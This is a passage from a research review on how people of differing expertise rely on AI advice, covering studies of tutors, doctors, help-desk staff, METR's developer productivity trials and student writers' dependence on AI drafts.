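| Wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |

The non-tutors followed the AI more than the tutors did. Averaged over all versions of the task, the non-tutors were right 74.7% of the time and the tutors 71.2%, but the non-tutors were also more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Both groups would have been right 80% of the time if they had accepted every AI verdict.

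Chen and colleagues did not collect first answers, but net switching can be roughly estimated from the columns. Good advice corrected about 18% of the errors tutors would otherwise have made, and bad advice led them to get wrong about 30% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. For non-tutors, the figures were about 40% and 47%. The tutors were more resistant to advice in general, with no sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad. If both groups kept behaving this way, the tutors' caution would help them only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

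The contrast is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. When Chen and colleagues tested directly whether AI help raised accuracy more for one group than the other, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether doctors can tell good advice from bad

Studies of doctors come closer to measuring that discernment. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, asked 68 novice physicians and 12 experienced radiologists to decide from lung scans whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. The novices were medical students or doctors in their first year of practice, and the radiologists averaged about nine years of experience. Each participant diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. An introductory video told them that the AI was 90% accurate.

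In the main group of 47 novices, 77% were right without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. These novices saw the advice alongside the scan, so the researchers inferred their first opinions from what they said while thinking aloud. Eight of them leaned towards the wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, and about half of the eight switched to the right one. Of the 36 who leaned towards the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, about a third gave it up. Both estimates assume that people kept their opinion when the AI agreed with it. The difference suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, although eight people are too few to measure it well.

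Ten of the 12 radiologists were right without advice, ten with correct advice and eight with wrong advice. They were more likely than the novices to ignore correct advice that contradicted them. But they did not do significantly better than the novices when the AI was wrong, so their greater willingness to ignore advice did not reliably protect them from its mistakes.

Jussupow and colleagues estimate that the novices would reach 87% accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time. By the same calculation, the radiologists would reach about 82%, slightly below the 83% they reached alone. A single diagnosis shifts each of the radiologists' percentages by eight points, so this comparison only illustrates how an expert could gain nothing from consulting a good AI.

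Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a larger experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. But the label had no significant effect on how accurately either group diagnosed the X-rays.

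The radiologists did cope better with wrong advice. About 28% of them rejected it both times, compared with 17% of the other physicians. Another 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times, compared with 42% of the others. The doctors gave no answer before they saw the advice, so they might have made some of these mistakes without it.

### Help-desk staff at both ends of a career

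As people gain experience, they may become both better at judging advice and more resistant to it. Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that the ability to judge advice grows quickly at first and then levels off, while aversion to the advice is strongest among the most experienced. If so, people in the middle of their careers should benefit most from an algorithm's advice.

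They tested this at a large Indian technology company with 154 IT support staff, who had up to 15 years' experience. The staff spend part of each day on "help tickets", requests to fix problems such as a lost password. A new tool read each ticket, suggested solutions from a library of about 7,000, and carried out the one the employee picked. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. Most employees received four tickets to resolve by hand and the same four with the tool.

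Staff with moderate experience resolved significantly more tickets with the tool than without it. The most experienced did about equally well both ways, and the least experienced did worse with the tool.

Both junior and senior staff often handed tickets back without trying any of the suggestions, even when the top one was correct. Junior staff tended to hand back the hard tickets, which took colleagues at their level about nine minutes longer on average than the ones they attempted. The tickets senior staff handed back were no harder than the rest. In interviews, junior staff said they could not tell whether a suggestion was right and would rather fix the problem by hand than repair the damage from a bad suggestion.

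This is an exception to the idea that novices accept whatever an AI gives them. A student who accepts a weak sentence loses little, whereas these employees would have been running commands on their company's servers. When novices know that a mistake could do serious harm, they may refuse advice because they cannot judge it.

Among the tickets people attempted with the tool, success rose with experience, which fits the claim about ability. But Allen and Choudhury call this part of the analysis exploratory because employees chose which tickets to attempt. Senior and junior staff also received different tickets, although the same rise and fall appeared within the middle grade alone.

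### Seniority, skill and confidence

The experienced people in these studies were not always more skilled. Three studies recorded how people performed without the AI, and the experienced group did not do significantly better in any of them. The radiologists' 83% was not significantly different from the novices' 77%, the tutors were no more accurate than the online panel, and success with manual help tickets rose only slightly with years in IT. Logg and colleagues chose their professionals by occupation. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, the professionals averaged 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the online workers. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists were clearly better at the task than the other physicians, but every case came with advice, so the study did not show how either group performed without it.

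Much of the evidence that "experts" discount AI is therefore about people with a certain job or a long career. Whether they were wrong to discount it depends partly on how accurate their own judgment is. The expert in the 100-case example has good reason to keep her answers because she is right in 85 cases, but a tutor who judges praise no better than a beginner lacks that reason.

In some of the data, experience also did not predict reliance. None of the traits that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice. Among the novices who diagnosed COPD, neither clinical experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be misled, but those novices had at most a year of practice, so their experience varied little.

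Researchers can get around the problem by creating the skill in the laboratory. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two imaginary crops would need. They gave participants a good rule of thumb for one crop and left them to learn about the other by trial and error. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI.

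When the AI made systematic errors on the crop that participants understood, those who were more accurate than the AI delegated fewer decisions to it. On the unfamiliar crop, participants at every level of performance relied less on the AI when it made systematic errors. Knowing the crop seems to have helped people judge whether the AI was more accurate than they were, rather than only whether it made mistakes.

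Participants were not fully rational, because errors on the unfamiliar crop also made them less willing to use the AI on the familiar one, where its predictions were still the best possible. A radiologist who has seen an AI fail on rare diseases might likewise stop trusting it on common ones. However, Erlei and colleagues studied people handing decisions over to an AI, and people might respond differently if they could compare the AI's answer with their own.

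Other experiments have measured perceived expertise instead. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and let them request a plan from an AI. Participants who were confident in their own planning asked for it less, and those who were confident in the AI asked for it more. The experiment on AI that sometimes withholds its advice also found a difference in acceptance between people who rated their expertise high and those who rated it low. Neither finding shows that the confident people were better at the task.

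In a second experiment with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose who would see the AI's plan. Seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves, even though those who relied on AI plans often missed a key step that the researchers had deleted from the plans. In the first experiment, people who declined the advice also became more confident in themselves. Self-confidence can therefore rise whether people use an AI's advice or ignore it, so it is a poor guide to whether they needed the help.

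### Why people keep their own answer

People know the reasons behind their own opinion but often see only the adviser's conclusion. Experienced people usually have more reasons of their own, which partly explains why they give advice less weight. The help-desk tool presented its suggestions as short labels such as "Start AWS Cluster". An employee with 13 years' experience told Allen and Choudhury that these labels often left out information needed to judge a solution, and that staff could not run one "blindly". This objection is sensible when the expert knows something the AI does not, but weaker when the AI has made better use of the same information.

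People also favour their own answers for less sensible reasons. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants chose which estimate would decide their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but 66% chose it over their own. Campagner and colleagues found a similar attachment in data on clinicians reading MRI scans. Their measure of "self-anchoring" compares the odds of wrongly keeping an answer with the odds of rightly giving it up. It would be 1 if the two were equally likely, and for MRI it was 6.94.

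Senior people may also have more to lose by accepting a mistake. Experienced help-desk staff worried that a bad solution might bring down a key server, and felt they would be held responsible. The 100-case example counts every mistake equally. But if a mistake the expert adopts from the AI is more than about 1.8 times as bad for her as one of her own that the AI could have corrected, her selective habits are the better choice even when the AI is right in 95 of the cases. This may be the right calculation only for her, since a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether it came from the doctor or the AI.

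Professional identity is a popular explanation with less direct support. The auditors who felt their AI skills were under threat discounted good advice that drew on AI. But among the doctors reading X-rays, strength of professional identity did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The help-desk staff said they did not see the tool as a threat to their jobs, yet the veterans among them still rejected its suggestions.

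Reconciling two opinions takes effort, and many people avoid it. When the AI contradicted them, some of the doctors in Jussupow and colleagues' study sided with whichever they trusted more, themselves or the AI, without going back to the scan. Others checked only the evidence for one side. One doctor had seen clear signs of COPD, but the AI advised that the patient did not have it. He settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that let him agree with the AI without calling the patient healthy. This diagnosis was wrong. The experienced radiologists made this kind of compromise more often than the novices.

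A few doctors reconsidered both their own reasoning and the AI's. They felt fairly confident afterwards, but so did doctors who had dismissed the AI by inventing a fault, such as a badly rendered image. Doctors who had given up their own diagnosis and deferred to the AI were the least confident.

Explanations can make a disagreement easier to examine, but reading them takes time. In the tutoring experiment, adding an explanation to GPT-4's verdict raised the average time per judgement from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13, without significantly improving accuracy. Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Jussupow and colleagues concede that weighing both sides carefully may take too long in a busy hospital.

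## Who gains from assistance, and when it slows skilled people down

Some researchers find that AI improves novices' work most, which narrows the gap between them and experts, while others find that experienced people gain most, which widens it. In one well-known trial, experts worked more slowly with AI than without it. These findings can all be correct, because the studies differed in the task, the time allowed and the quality of the AI.

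### Novices gained most in customer support

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between novice and experienced workers comes from technical support. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied agents who solved business customers' problems by online chat. An assistant built on a GPT model suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it.

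Their 2023 working paper covered 5,179 agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and novices and less-skilled agents resolved 34% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little, a finding that *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, also reports. In the version published in 2025, the most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

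A 34% gain can close most of the gap between a novice and a veteran. If a novice resolves two issues an hour and a veteran three, the assistant raises the novice's rate to about 2.7 and hardly changes the veteran's.

The assistant seems to have worked by spreading the methods of the best agents. Its model was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and less-skilled agents wrote more like highly skilled ones once they had it. Veterans gained little from suggestions that resembled what they would have written anyway. The task also suited this kind of help because many customers have the same problems and an agent can drop a poor suggestion before the customer sees it. By contrast, a bad suggestion could have damaged a server at the Indian technology company whose junior help-desk staff did worse with an AI tool.

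*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and skill formation, reports that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had probably learned something from it, because their speed should have dropped back if they had only been copying its suggestions. But this result covers only speed during interruptions at work, and experiments that take the AI away on purpose are a stricter test of learning.

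Other studies have found the same pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites an experiment in which ChatGPT raised productivity on professional writing tasks and narrowed the gap between workers, and three field experiments at large firms in which an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks developers completed, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings. It reports no detectable fall in the number of customers who had to try again, and signs that the AI disrupted the way top-performing agents worked. An average improvement can therefore hide harm to the people who were already best at the job.

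### Experienced people did better on open-ended work

Data analysis gives an experienced person more chances to use what she knows. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) studied 36 graduate students in a data science course for product managers. Some had computer science degrees, while others came from business and had little technical training. The students worked in an online programming notebook with Google's Gemini built in.

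The students first did four exercises in class, each lasting about 15 minutes, and used AI for half of them. Over the semester, they did four longer assignments. They had about two weeks for each and could use Gemini as much as they wanted. The assignments used a dataset of 1,360 video games into which the researchers had inserted errors. Students had to clean the data, explore it, build a simple prediction model and present their findings. Before the course, the researchers checked that simple instructions to Gemini or ChatGPT were not enough to complete the work.

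Under time pressure, AI may have removed the advantage of technical experience. With ample time, students with more technical experience did better, while familiarity with AI and self-rated communication skills did not significantly predict success. The way students used AI may explain why experience helped. In more than 7,000 logged actions, experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used AI to improve their plans, for example by asking for better charts. Novices mostly used it to get past an immediate obstacle, such as an error message.

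The gap between novices and experts depends on how much time they have, because novices run out of things to do sooner. In 15 minutes, a novice with AI can produce working code, and an expert can do little more. Given two weeks, the expert can notice that the dates are in two formats, ask a better question and reject a misleading chart, while the novice may stop when the code runs.

This study shows that experience still matters when everyone has AI. It can't show that AI widens the gap, though it is often grouped with evidence for that claim. Every student had AI for the long assignments, so Ma and colleagues could not compare the gap with what it would have been without AI. The short and long tasks also used different data, so time may not explain the whole difference between them. The students used a Gemini model from early 2025, which is far behind current ones.

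The evidence from professional programmers covers many more people. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code. Given one human-written and one AI-written function (a self-contained block of code), it scores the AI-written one higher 96% of the time. They applied it to 5 million functions written in the programming language Python between 2019 and 2024, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US by the end of that period.

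Newcomers to GitHub, a site for sharing code, used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

Output showed the opposite pattern. Moving from no AI use to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project. The rise was 6.2% among senior users, while early-career users showed no statistically significant change. AI use was also associated with more new combinations of software libraries (packages of ready-made code), almost entirely among senior developers.

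Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They compared each developer's output at different times, so fixed differences between people cannot explain the results, but changes in a person's circumstances could. For example, a new project might lead a developer both to write more code and to use more AI. Commits are also a crude measure of output, since a developer can save the same work in one commit or five. Errors in detecting AI-written code probably make the estimates smaller than the true effects.

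These results seem to conflict with the field experiments in which less experienced developers gained most, possibly because employees at a large firm are usually assigned their tasks, while open-source developers often choose what to build. AI can help a beginner a lot when they know exactly what to produce, but deciding what is worth producing takes knowledge of the project.

### When guidance gets in an expert's way

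Research on teaching suggests one reason help might slow an expert down. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) describe an "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners loses its value for more knowledgeable learners and can even make them do worse.

Working memory can hold only a few new items at once. People get around this limit with schemas, organised knowledge that lets them treat many details as a single familiar thing. A beginner looking at a wiring diagram sees a dozen lines and symbols, while an electrician sees a circuit for a light with two switches. Written guidance organises some of these details for the beginner. The electrician already has a schema for the circuit, so she gains nothing from the extra work of reading the text and matching it to the diagram.

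Kalyuga and two colleagues tested this with trade apprentices in the 1990s. At first, the apprentices learned better from circuit diagrams with built-in explanations, because they couldn't follow the diagrams alone. After more training, they did better with the diagrams alone.

An AI draft can similarly burden an expert, who has to compare it with the answer she already has in mind. But Kalyuga and his colleagues studied learning from teaching materials, so their results do not show that AI slows down skilled workers. Testing that would require a trial with people doing their own jobs.

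### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards.

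Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and AI was allowed for 136 of them. On those, developers could use any tool or none, and they most often used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

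Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), so their mistake was specifically about AI. Outside experts were even further off. The 34 economists predicted time savings of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

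The developers' mistaken belief helps explain the slowdown, because AI was optional and they could have stopped using it had they noticed that it was wasting their time. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the time feel shorter or make a slower method worth choosing.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent slightly more of their time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the solution without it.

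For the second half of the tasks, Becker and colleagues also asked developers to rate their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and how much documentation or searching they would need. Developers gave these ratings before they knew whether AI would be allowed. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 for experience, and on tasks they could do entirely from memory.

The developers' comments fit this pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) for the first time, and estimated the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said AI could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

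This is the trial's closest link to the expertise reversal effect, but Becker and colleagues call the evidence only moderate. The sample was too small for reliable comparisons between types of task. They also found signs that other factors mattered, including project size, the AI's unreliability and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. All 16 developers were experts, so the trial can't show whether novices would have gained from the same tools on the same tasks.

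Earlier experiments had found large time savings from AI, but mostly on self-contained exercises. In one, developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote a very basic web server 56% faster than those without it. The AI's training data probably included many examples of such code, and none of the developers had the advantage over it of five years' experience with the project.

### How one tool can produce all three results

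A small calculation shows how one kind of assistance can narrow the gap, widen it or slow experts down. Suppose a person spends m minutes getting an answer from the AI and checking it. The answer is usable with probability p. If it isn't, she does the whole task herself, which takes T minutes. Her average time with AI is

m + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only if pT is greater than m, which is the earlier rule for deciding when to consult an aid, with time in place of accuracy. T is small for an expert who knows the task well, so she has little time to save, but she can lose as many minutes to a failed attempt as anyone else.

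In the invented examples below, a novice needs 240 minutes alone and an expert needs 60, so the gap between them is 180 minutes.

| Situation | Novice with AI (minutes) | Expert with AI (minutes) | Gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI: p = 0.4, m = 30 for both | 174 | 66 | 108 |
| Reliable AI: p = 0.9, m = 30 for both | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| Reliable AI, but the novice asks and checks badly: p = 0.3, m = 60 for the novice | 228 | 36 | 192 |

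With the unreliable AI, the novice saves more than an hour and the expert loses six minutes. Studies of this same tool could therefore correctly find that it narrows the gap between novices and experts or that it slows experts down, depending on whether they compared the two groups or looked only at experts. A more reliable AI saves the expert time too.

In the last row the AI is just as capable, but the task now requires the user to explain in detail what she wants, and the novice doesn't know what to ask for. The expert still saves 24 minutes while the novice saves only 12, so the gap grows. The data science students and open-source developers may have been in a similar position.

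The calculation assumes that people can recognise an unusable answer. If the novice submits it anyway, she will look much faster in a study that measures only speed, even though her work is worse. For example, on a task that GPT-4 did badly, management consultants who used it were less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not.

### What changed by early 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were using more capable AI agents, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part, and the data covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. As before, the researchers decided at random whether developers could use AI for each task.

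| Trial and group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

With AI, a task that would have taken a returning developer 100 minutes took about 82, and one that would have taken a new recruit 100 minutes took about 96. METR describes the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which some readers have mistaken for a slowdown. The minus sign means that tasks took less time. The confidence intervals for both groups include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.

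METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

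Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five take 90 minutes and the other five take 30, so the true average saving is 40%. If she submits only the first five because she doesn't want to do the others without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%. The measured saving also shrinks if the developers who benefit most from AI don't take part. METR therefore thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

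Other problems make the size of the bias hard to judge. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers worked on one task while agents worked on another, so they had trouble saying how long each took. Some also did not finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a 20% speedup. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains and does not offer the figure as a best guess.

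Time saved, even when measured perfectly, does not fully capture how much someone benefits from AI. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Speed overstates the benefit when someone uses AI to quickly finish a task she would not otherwise have thought worth doing, while time saved on a fixed task can understate it if AI lets her take on more valuable work.

By late 2026 METR was trying a design in which everyone has AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. No one had to work without AI, so the design avoids the refusals that biased the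 previous trial. But it measures only the difference between the two models, not how much either one helps compared with no AI.

### How current models compare with skilled people

The 2025 slowdown was measured with a much earlier generation of AI. In March 2025, during METR's first trial, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The trial's tasks averaged two hours for developers who knew the code, and would probably have taken a skilled developer new to it longer, so it is not surprising that the AI often failed at them.

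Models have improved quickly since then. METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated those measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The gains in coding and mathematics owe much to reinforcement learning, a training method that is easier to apply when a computer can check the answers.

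In the calculation above, p has probably risen for coding, so an expert is now more likely to save time even on code she knows well. But a test of a model working alone does not measure how much faster a person works with it. The expert still has to explain the task and check the result, and she may know things about the project that no one has written down.

Models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America describes two. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these tasks too. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

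OpenAI similarly reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set of tasks, which were easier to do and to check. Skilled people may therefore still lose time to AI on work that is hard to specify and check, though METR's trials did not test this directly.

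## How less experienced users come to depend on AI drafts and answers

An AI draft saves a novice time partly because she no longer has to make the decisions involved in writing it. But writers often find out what they think by making those decisions. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as problem solving, in which people plan, put ideas into words and review the result, moving back and forth between these activities as they run into problems. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia later distinguished two ways of writing. In "knowledge telling", the writer sets down what she already knows. In "knowledge transforming", she finds a gap in her argument while trying to make a point clear, and changes her mind.

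Hossain (2026) applies this distinction to AI in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*. A student who uses AI to tidy up ideas she already understands loses little, but if she has it produce the argument, she skips the work that would have developed her understanding.

### Framing and drafting an essay

An experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) included an essay question about O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years". In the story, two friends, Bob and Jimmy, agree to meet at the same New York restaurant twenty years later. Bob goes west and returns on the agreed night as a wanted criminal. Jimmy, now a policeman, recognises him and sends a colleague to arrest him. Writers had to judge whether Bob's decision to wait at the restaurant site for twenty years was wise, and explain what it reveals about friendship and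 duty. Some participants saw a complete AI answer beside the question.

The writer first has to decide what "wise" means here. Perhaps Bob was foolish to trust a friend he had not seen for so long, or was right to keep his word at any cost. She may also notice that the question gets the plot wrong, since Bob spent those years in the West. The AI's answer repeated the mistake and called Bob's choice a mix of loyalty and misguided hope. A student who starts from this answer has a reasonable position, but she has not compared it with any other and may not be able to defend it.

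If she wrote the first draft herself, she would have to return to the story for evidence, and might find that a detail she remembered does not support her point. The AI's answer gives her evidence that already fits its argument. It also misquotes Bob as saying that twenty years is not long enough to change "the shape of a man's nose". In the published story, he says it is not long enough to change a man's nose "from a Roman to a pug". A student who looked up the line would have avoided this small error.

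### Why novices revise the surface

Nancy Sommers compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics, in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (1980). Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. The students mostly looked for better words and removed repetition. The experienced writers tried to find the shape of their argument and imagined how a reader would respond to it. Sommers concluded that the students were willing to revise but had no methods for reorganising a whole essay.

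A fluent AI draft contains few of the faults that the students in Sommers's study knew how to fix. If the sentences already read well, a novice may think there is nothing left to revise, even if the argument is weak. This is an inference from the study, because its participants revised their own drafts rather than AI drafts.

A draft can also act as an anchor, a starting point that people do not move far enough from. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 after the low number and 45 after the high one. David Jansson and Steven Smith found a similar effect in design, which is closer to writing. In their 1991 work on "design fixation," engineers who saw an example before designing something themselves tended to reproduce its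 features, including its faults.

An AI draft probably anchors its reader in a similar way. Reading that Bob was loyal but misguided brings to mind evidence for that view. Changing the view also takes more work than changing the wording, because a user can replace "misguided" with "unwise" in a second but would have to discard the paragraph to argue that Bob was right. An experienced critic may already have her own interpretation to compare with the draft, but a novice often has none. None of the studies in this section tested whether AI drafts anchor novices more strongly than experts.

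The final check is also harder for people who didn't first attempt the work themselves. Writers who struggled with a claim remember that it was shaky and look at it again, but someone checking an AI draft has no such memory, and the weak claims read as smoothly as the strong ones. One worker surveyed for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) described getting negative feedback from colleagues on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write. She said, "I'm not sure how I could have improved the text that ChatGPT wrote."

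### What overlap with an AI draft can show

Welzel and Vincent measured how much of an AI's text ends up in people's own writing. They recruited 54 online workers and excluded seven who had used outside tools, leaving 47. Each person did two tasks, one with AI help. For the question about Bob, the help was the complete answer. For a creative task, rewriting the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, it was a short outline.

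The simplest of their four measures, Jaccard similarity, is

overlap = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

Any two essays about the same story share some words, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the AI's text with essays by people who had never seen it, as a baseline. The table shows the results for the question about Bob.

| Similarity to the AI's answer | Writers who did not see it | Writers who saw it |
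|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Shared words used as the same part of speech | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Similar meaning, as scored by a language model | 0.670 | 0.707 |
| Matching positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.070 | 0.147 |

All the differences except the one in meaning were statistically significant, but the difference in wording was small. If each text had 100 distinct words, writers who had not seen the AI's answer would share about 19 words with it, and those who had seen it would share about 23. In the creative task, only tone moved significantly closer to the AI's outline. This might mean that outlines influence people less than full answers do, but the tasks also differed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the outline from that of the task.

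Overlap with the AI's text does not prove over-reliance, because a writer may adopt a good sentence after thinking carefully about it. Welzel and Vincent did not score the essays for quality, so they could not tell whether borrowing from the AI made the essays worse. They therefore call what they measured "adoption."

Low overlap in wording doesn't prove that people wrote independently of the AI either. Of the 23 people who saw the outline, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who saw the full answer. Yet the outline barely changed the overlap, presumably because people put its ideas in their own words. Across both tasks, 28 of the 47 said they would have written something different without the AI.

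Counting the people who copied the misquoted line about Bob's nose would have measured over-reliance more directly than any of the four scores, because they could have corrected the error from the story in front of them. Welzel and Vincent say they checked the AI's suggestions for accuracy and included nothing incorrect, so they seem to have missed the misquotation.

### Four ways students rely on AI

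Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university about how they use AI when they write, and interviewed 14 of them. Students rated 20 statements about reliance from 1 to 7. Hossain sorted the students into four types according to the group of statements they agreed with most.

Strategic users choose when to use AI and check what it produces. Instrumental users give it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dialogic users develop ideas by going back and forth with it. Dependent users hand over the writing and revise the result very little.

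The table shows what predicted each type, as odds ratios. For example, 0.37 means that one more point of AI literacy multiplied a student's odds of being instrumental rather than strategic by 0.37.

| Type | Share of students | AI literacy | Past exposure to AI | Belief that AI is useful and that they can use it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | (comparison group) | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
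| Instrumental | 30.9% | 0.37 | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | 0.25 | 3.29 | 2.11 |
| Dependent | 4.5% | 0.11 | 6.83 | 2.07 |

Students who knew more about AI were more likely to be strategic, while those who had used it more were more likely to be one of the other three types. Belief in AI's value raised the odds of each of those three about equally and was the best predictor of how heavily students relied on AI overall. Hossain concludes that teaching students about AI may change how they use it without reducing how much they use it.

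The figures for dependent students make the effects of AI knowledge and exposure look larger than they are. The reported averages imply that the literacy score is the mean of two scales, knowledge of AI and past exposure to it, and exposure also appears separately in the model. With exposure held constant, a point of knowledge raises the literacy score by only half a point, so it cuts the odds of being dependent to about a third, rather than a ninth. A point of exposure also raises the literacy score by half a point, which partly offsets its separate effect, so it multiplies those odds by about 2.3, rather than 6.8. These estimates are uncertain because only 17 students were dependent.

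Some of the link between knowledge and strategic use also comes from overlap between the questions. Students scored higher on knowledge if they said they could detect errors in AI output, and higher on strategic use if they said they checked for them.

The four types are also less distinct than their names suggest. Instrumental and dialogic students gave survey answers too similar to separate the two groups reliably. The strategic group includes people who hardly use AI. Answering an open question, 47 students said they refused to use it on principle, and Hossain reports that they had scored as light strategic users. If all 47 were in the strategic group, they made up more than a third of it.

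The survey probably undercounts dependent students, since few people like to admit handing in work they have barely read. In the interviews, students tended to attribute dependence to other people or say they had outgrown it. One said, "I realized my grades were going up... but I wasn't actually learning anything."

### How often people follow a faulty answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three main experiments to test whether people would accept deliberately wrong answers to reasoning tasks. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

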